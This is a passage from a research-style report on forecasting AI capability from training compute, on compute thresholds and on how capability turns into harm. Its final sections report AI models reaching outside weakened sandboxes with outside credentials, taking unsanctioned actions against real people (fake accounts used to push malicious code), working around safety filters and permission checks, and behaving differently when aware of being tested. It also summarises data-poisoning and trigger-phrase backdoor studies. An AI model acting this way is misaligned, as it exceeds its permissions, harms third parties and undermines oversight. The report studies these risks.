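*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a stricter kind of threshold. Transformers, the standard design for language models, process text in a series of layers, and the paper presents a retrieval puzzle that a transformer cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. This limit holds whichever metric is used. Abilities that require several steps of reasoning in sequence might have similar minimums, but the puzzle is artificial, and nobody has calculated such a minimum for an ability that worries governments.

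The 2023 paper recommended continuous metrics for forecasting, but Schaeffer's later work found that these can remove sudden jumps without making performance predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* followed five model families through each step of scoring on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On one set of hard science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, only about 40 percent of the questions met that threshold. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, a continuous metric, did not restore it, because it also depends on how much probability the model gives to wrong answers.

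### Ten training runs for each model size

Most charts of emergence show only one model at each size, so they don't show how much results vary by chance. A model's parameters start as random numbers that depend on the random seed. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting parameter by about 10^−10 had as much effect as replacing all of them.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, who compared models of the same size trained from different random seeds. On many tasks, Zhao's team found that some models reliably solved the task while the rest failed entirely. Larger models were more likely to succeed. Suppose that two in ten small models master a task, five in ten medium-sized ones and nine in ten large ones. The average score then rises smoothly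 with size, even though each model either masters the task or fails. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) counts this split between success and failure among the discontinuities that remain when continuous metrics smooth out other jumps. When a company trains only one very large model, whether that model masters such a task depends partly on chance.

Baherwani's team at New York University studied when in training an ability appears and what changes inside the model when it does. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved 154 copies during each training run. The study covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

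Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying task, the prompt contained a string of tokens, then repeated it without the last token, which the model had to supply. The other tasks were to finish a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two named people was the recipient in a sentence.

All ten models learned to copy at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some never did at smaller sizes. Those that learned did so at widely different times, though larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. This probability is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot explain the jump.

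The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens. Each head assigns its own weights to those tokens. Before the jump, two of the heads involved in copying spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated its weight on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied.

To find out whether the attention patterns caused the improvement, the researchers tried a transplant:

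1. They took the last saved copy of a model that failed the task and the first that succeeded, and ran the same prompt through both.
2. In the failing copy, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the successful copy and left everything else alone.
3. They recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose, and repeated this for every head.
4. They transplanted the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together.

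This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the failing copy already had most of what the task required and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. Because the researchers selected the heads by their effect on the same prompt, they were bound to find some that helped. But the heads they found for different copying prompts overlapped, on average, almost five times as much as randomly chosen heads would have, which suggests a shared mechanism.

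They then used an artificial puzzle to study why such patterns are hard to learn. The model sees a row of 16 zeros and ones. Each digit of the answer depends on whether three particular positions in the row contain an odd or an even number of ones, and the model has to learn which three. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly each time it learned the right positions for another digit. When each digit depended on eight positions instead, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the puzzle in under 1,000 when the researchers biased its attention toward the right positions. Models with more attention heads learned faster, perhaps because each head searches separately. This might help explain why larger models pick up abilities earlier and more reliably.

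Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. An average over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the result for any single prompt. This fits a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and colleagues that models learn many small skills abruptly, and that these jumps add up to the smooth curve of a scaling law.

### What small models can show about frontier ones

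By the 6ND rule, the largest of these Pythia models took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP to train on 300 billion tokens, or about 1/135,000 of 10^26 FLOP. Researchers can train ten of each small model and examine them at every stage, but a company is unlikely to repeat a frontier training run ten times to measure the role of luck. One clear jump in a continuous measure is also enough to refute the claim that every jump comes from the scoring rule.

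But these experiments cannot show how often frontier abilities arrive this way. Copying a string depends on a few attention patterns, while breaking into a computer network takes many skills. If a model learns those skills at different times, its overall performance may improve gradually. A model may also have every skill but one, so that learning the last one improves its performance suddenly. Frontier models also go through reinforcement learning, which Pythia did not. Baherwani's team leaves open whether the findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

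A jump during training is different from a jump from one model to the next. The Pythia experiments found sharp changes within single training runs. As model size increased, the chance of success rose and the average learning time fell. A government would mostly see finished models, so it might not be able to tell whether a new ability had appeared suddenly or over months of training.

### Why a smooth curve gives little warning

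Larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack, but the point at which an ability appears depends on the training recipe and on how researchers test for it. Some elementary skills do appear suddenly in small models, while many of the published jumps look sharp because of the scoring rule. The evidence doesn't settle whether frontier abilities appear suddenly. Whether an ability is unpredictable depends on what the forecaster has measured. When Lourie, Hu and Cho predicted performance from loss alone, only 39 percent of tasks followed a simple law.

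Smooth progress of the kind Schaeffer describes can still produce surprises. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which small models scored close to chance. The models' loss on the correct answers was improving, but the researchers could not predict from this when the scores would start to rise. Forecasting an ability from a smooth measure requires knowing what level of that measure makes the ability useful. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 95 percent lifts the success rate from about 0.5 percent to 8 percent. Raising it to 99 percent lifts the success rate to about 60 percent. A forecaster who doesn't know how many steps the task has, or how reliable the model is at each, can't tell how close the model is to succeeding.

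Small errors in predicting the loss at which an ability appears also become large errors in predicting the compute it requires. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25. Suppose forecasters expect an ability to appear at that level, but it requires a reducible loss 10 percent lower. The difference is just over 1 percent of Chinchilla's total loss, but a developer would need about twice as much compute to reach the lower level. If the ability instead required a reducible loss 10 percent higher, it would appear at about half the expected compute.

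Some abrupt changes may also not appear in the loss curve. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. They report an abrupt shift from fragments to coherent words that did not show up in the loss. One model this small is weak evidence, but the finding is consistent with the Pythia results.

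Nobody may think to test for abilities that a model wasn't trained to have, which also makes them hard to catch. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose developers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that made the model discuss any topic.

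## Why equal training compute yields unequal capability

Even if nobody can predict when a particular ability will arrive, a law with a single compute threshold depends on models trained with more compute being generally more capable. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was the stronger model.

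Better training methods, reinforcement learning and extra computation during use can all make one model more capable than another with the same training compute. To measure these effects, researchers need a way to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

### One scale for models and tests

A single benchmark can compare only models of similar ability. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. Two much later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would both do extremely well on WinoGrande, an easy test of commonsense reading. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together:

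score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on both of their benchmarks. The scores depend on C and D only through their difference, so the researchers had to choose a zero point, and they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent.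 Epoch AI publishes an updated version of these estimates, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

One number can't describe a model completely. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a test of repairing software and worse on one that involves images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. The index measures general ability reasonably well, but it is biased toward mathematics and reasoning because so many benchmarks test them.

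### Falling compute requirements

Ho and colleagues then used the index to estimate algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training methods. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate k from models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. The team had enough data for three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.
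2. Use k to work out b for models at the frontier, and measure how fast b rises. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert that rise into compute. A gain of 0.297 is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

By this estimate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP one year later and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP two years later.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain each year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. Over two years, these compound to 16-fold and 400-fold. After also allowing for statistical error, the researchers put the range at 1 to 50 times a year. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

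They did leave out distilled models, which are usually small and are trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The teacher's training compute isn't part of the student's final training run, so the student looks more efficient than it is. If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP and the student 10^24, the student's figure leaves out 99 percent of the compute behind its abilities, but it is the right figure for another developer who already has access to the teacher. Training on large amounts of AI-written data causes a similar problem.

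### Savings that appear only at large scale

The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho's team lacked the data to test this assumption in detail, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain an estimate that algorithms had made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The estimate came from an earlier paper led by Ho, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

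The researchers, most of them at MIT, took a small transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the gains overlapped, the combined improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of network, was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying the individual gains.

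In a comparison across a range of model sizes, LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, but the changes made to transformers since 2017 reduced the compute needed by about the same proportion at every size.

The other improvement that depended on scale was the switch from the 2020 advice on model size to Hoffmann's balance of parameters and training text. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the new balance a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

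This is an extrapolation from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in data on historical models and found it negligible. The experiments isolate causes better, because compute and methods improved together in the historical data, but they provide little evidence about training runs at 10^25 FLOP.

If savings are the same at every scale, a small developer can match a frontier model cheaply by waiting a few years. If many savings appear only in large training runs, small developers benefit less and compute remains a better way to tell developers apart. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which treats Gundlach's result as conclusive, illustrates the difference with two formulas. In the usual formula, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute.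 In the extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only up to the level of the available compute. Suppose A rises from 10 to 100 while T stays at 10. Capability rises from 100 to 1,000 under the first formula and stays at 100 under the second.

The same paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their compute kept growing. If so, researchers with less compute might have found more methods that work at small scale, and past experience would be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve under a compute limit.

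Gundlach's team studied pretraining loss and left improvements in data and tokenizers out of the total because the estimates were too uncertain. Ho's sixfold figure comes from benchmark scores, so it includes anything that raises those scores. In Ho's data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which suggests that some of the apparent efficiency gain came from reinforcement learning.

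### Equal loss and unequal scores

Reinforcement learning doesn't affect a model's pretraining loss, so differences in capability between models with equal loss give some idea of what the later training stages add. In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The table also includes the earlier estimates by Ho's team, which rank the models in the same order.

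| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
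| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

"Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude and OpenAI losses come from different code, so they can't be compared.

The three Sonnets span 10 points despite nearly equal losses. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year on its index. At that pace, 22 points would take more than three and a half years. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of these four OpenAI models, but o3 scored 12 points higher.

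These comparisons are direct evidence about loss but only indirect evidence about compute, because two models can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 gives better evidence about compute. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's success to OpenAI's work on scaling up post-training (the training that follows pretraining), which had previously used only a small share of total training compute. A developer could therefore increase post-training compute many times over, and gain a great deal of capability, without adding much to the total.

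Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. For instance, Ho's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is for a version that could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. The gaps in the table therefore reflect both reinforcement learning and inference compute. Their effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning well.

Companies also adopted these methods at different times. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The user suggests that this is because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, but acknowledges that the data are sparse. If this explanation is right, the two companies would have got quite different results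 from the same compute in 2025.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models to argue that developers should use loss as a shared measure, including as a basis for common limits. The figures show that models with similar loss can differ greatly in capability. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

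Loss then began to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The second rate is about seven times the first, but this ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of about four to ten.

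One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw suggests that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and could apply the research and extra computing power it had accumulated within a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The user doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one emerges.

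In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same chart with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That would help outsiders separate the effect of extra compute from the effect of better methods.

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord has a more basic concern, that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but notes that OpenAI itself admits to using only a small amount of test data. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits text into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and loss per token can stay flat even as the model improves. This could make progress before 2026 look too slow, but it wouldn't explain a sudden fall two years after the change.

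Capability indices show no matching acceleration in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a possible explanation from three other METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Better use of long outputs can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two abilities has shifted from one OpenAI model to another. This is a hypothesis in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

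Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to METR, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was almost flat.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Some of the best models of 2026 took less compute to train than xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, if the outside estimate for Grok-3 is right.

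According to *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The low total therefore isn't the result of counting only pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out in reply that a statement about "most" models is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP.

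Nesov previously guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP each to train, and now thinks that at least some of them took less than a third of that. The guess relied on assumptions about prices, hardware and how efficiently Anthropic used its chips, and small errors in each can add up. Nesov also assumed that Anthropic trained in an 8-bit number format instead of a 16-bit one. Chips can perform at least twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit format, so the same chips running for the same time can produce quite different FLOP counts. Anyone estimating a rival's training compute, or a regulator checking a developer's figure, needs to know which format the developer used.

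### Compute spent on the task

Training compute is fixed once a model is finished, but the model's measured capability still depends on how much computation it can use for each task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how AI agents' performance changed with the number of tokens they could use. An agent can use a larger token budget for one long attempt, which gives it time to find and fix mistakes, or for several shorter attempts.

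Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25 percent. In AISI's set of cybersecurity tasks, about 8 percent took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve. One exercise, a simulated network called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated each model's time horizon for cybersecurity tasks. A model with a 2-hour horizon completes 80 percent of the tasks that would take a skilled person 2 hours. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, and a somewhat weaker model's from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. With the larger budget, the weaker model could handle tasks about twice as long as the best models could with the smaller one, so models can change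 rank when their budgets differ.

This extra compute is tiny compared with what training takes. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion active parameters would need about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for 50 million tokens, ignoring the extra work of handling long texts. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 2.5 million times as much. A single user can therefore get much more out of a model with compute that is negligible next to its training total.

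Tests with small token budgets miss much of what agents can do because longer tasks require more tokens. Across 289 tasks in cybersecurity and software engineering, the fewest tokens an agent used to succeed grew almost in proportion to the time a person would need. Agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute, millions for hour-long tasks, and billions for week-long tasks. When testers set a low limit, agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks first.

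Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. For models released over the past year, progress in cybersecurity looked about 60 percent faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. Both are common in hacking, so a test with a small budget is particularly likely to understate the danger from hacking.

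### Why compute still matters

Among models from the same period, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability, while a year of better methods adds about 0.30 and two years about 0.59. A tenfold lead in compute should therefore outweigh a one-year lag in methods, but not a two-year lag. A twofold lead is worth only 0.12, or about five months of progress. These figures are averages from an uncertain estimate, and they don't show the differences between model families that Ruan and colleagues found.

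The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the pretrained model. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers scaled models up because earlier ones "weren't smart enough" for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The article adds that in open-source projects, reinforcement learning works much better on models that had more pretraining compute. A company that uses less compute for pretraining may therefore gain less from later training stages.

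Better methods reduce the compute a developer needs, but not to a negligible amount. Nesov gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0. If it took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods discovered in 2026 are three times as efficient, a developer with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Epoch AI regarded GPT-5's low compute as an exception and expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5.

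Companies also need compute to discover better methods. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers have to train many models to learn which changes help, and if Gundlach's team is right, some of the most valuable changes show their full benefit only in large models. According to Epoch AI, giving a model of GPT-4.5's size the same post-training would have taken OpenAI too much time or too much compute for experiments. The usual figure for training compute covers only the run that produced the final model. A company with a lot of compute for experiments can therefore release a model with a modest training figure that a company with less could not have designed.

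## From capability to harm

A model's abilities do no damage by themselves. Someone has to have access to the model, the model has to go along with a harmful plan or start one, and the attempt has to succeed. The fourth premise, that more capability means more harm, skips these steps, and four terms help to separate them. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause serious harm if someone used or misdirected it, such as finding software flaws. Propensity is how readily a model behaves harmfully when it is able to. Exposure covers who has the model, what they use it for and what it can reach, such as the open internet. Realized harm is damage that has actually happened. A simple formula relates them:

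expected harm = N × p × s × d

N is the number of occasions on which the model could do harm (exposure), and p is the share of those occasions on which it attempts to (propensity). The chance that an attempt succeeds is s, which depends on the model's capability and the defenses in place, and d is the average damage from a success. Training compute most directly affects s and d. If a new model's attempts succeed three times as often, but its developer has trained it to make them only a tenth as often, expected harm falls by 70 percent, provided N and d stay the same.

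Each factor can change while training compute stays the same. A larger token budget raises s, as AISI's tests showed. A little further training can change p, and a decision to release a model changes N immediately. Software makers who fix flaws in their products lower s for every attacker.

### Cyber ability comes with general ability

General training has given at least one model a dangerous capability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as strong across the board but "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and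 autonomous behavior.

AISI's measurements suggest that this is common. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the best models' time horizon for cyber tasks, measured with 2.5 million tokens per task, doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. For software engineering in general, AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data. We would expect similar rates if the two skills had a common source, but the similarity doesn't prove that they do.

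Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. The tests had become too easy to measure how much better. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI's simulated company networks are a harder test. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The two versions probably differed little in training compute, so a regulator who knew only their training compute would have had no reason to expect the change.

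These networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. AISI doesn't claim to know how the results carry over to well-defended systems. Some skeptics also thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional, but two companies reaching a similar level at about the same time strengthens the case that cyber ability comes with general ability.

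### Biological knowledge and laboratory work

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems. It puts models' knowledge of chemistry and biology well beyond PhD level, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade association techUK. Researchers have directly tested the separate question of whether this knowledge helps an untrained person in a laboratory.

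*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

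Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) finished the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). So few people finished that these results can't rule out AI doubling or halving the success rate. Other results suggested a smaller benefit. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group got through. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

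The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out a larger effect from the much stronger models of late 2026. Computer-based studies are quicker to repeat. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on programming tasks. A study like this can measure help with planning and analysis, but not with hands-on lab work.

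Developers also judge the risks of their own models. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. When it released Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

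Anthropic reached the same decision on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams, some of them experts, worked on research problems with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it, and doubts that the method would give advance notice of a sudden leap.

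As models' general ability has grown, their knowledge of biology has therefore improved quickly, but the practical success of people using them has improved much more slowly, at least among novices. The evidence on experts is thinner, and most of it comes from the companies that sell the models.

### Propensity can fall while capability rises

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined which safety scores improve simply because models become more capable. It combined dozens of models' scores on general benchmarks into one measure of capability and checked how closely safety scores followed it. Scores for truthfulness and moral knowledge followed it closely, and many safety scores also rose with training compute. Scores for social bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) mostly did not. On a test of knowledge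 useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. Those models are now old, but the pattern makes sense because a larger model knows more, which helps on any safety test that is partly a knowledge test, while what it is willing to do depends more on how its developer trains it.

In recent tests, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, to see whether its models would reach outside. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios. The later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent.

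Mythos 5.2 was also Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity. It rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5. This kind of misbehavior fell to about a thirteenth of its earlier rate while the ability to do damage grew. The comparison is not direct evidence about the effect of compute, because Anthropic hasn't published the total training compute for either Mythos model.

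The figure may be low partly because models are aware that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites another of Anthropic's measures, based on readings from inside the model. In 43 percent of the transcripts from a separate behavioral audit, these readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

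An earlier incident involving Mythos 5 shows what the sandbox figures might mean in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change.

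Some undesirable tendencies get worse with model size. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in the text that a model learns from. Dillon Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned more than 20 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data that contained a small share of such examples. In most model families, the larger models learned the harmful behavior faster. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted documents in pretraining data to make models output gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the attack. Both results concern deliberate attacks, and neither shows that larger models behave worse when nobody has tampered with their data.

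### One model with two levels of access

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so their training compute is identical. Anyone can use Fable, but Pogorelec explains that its filters block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, and that a weaker model answers those requests instead. Organizations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser filters. The two products offer an attacker very different opportunities, but they fall on the same side of any training compute threshold.

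Exposure can also change quickly. Anthropic first gave only a limited group of organizations access to Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version with safeguards followed less than three months later. By contrast, the programmer Simon Willison noted in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos, was already generally available (Willison, 2026).

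Companies can also restrict what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when people get only a finished product, such as a software patch, than when they can steer the model themselves.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can cause harm even if outsiders never use it, and that risk comes from the combination of software systems, hardware and governance. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, usually to finish the user's task. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would mean 10,000 cases in a billion outputs.

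### What records of harm can show

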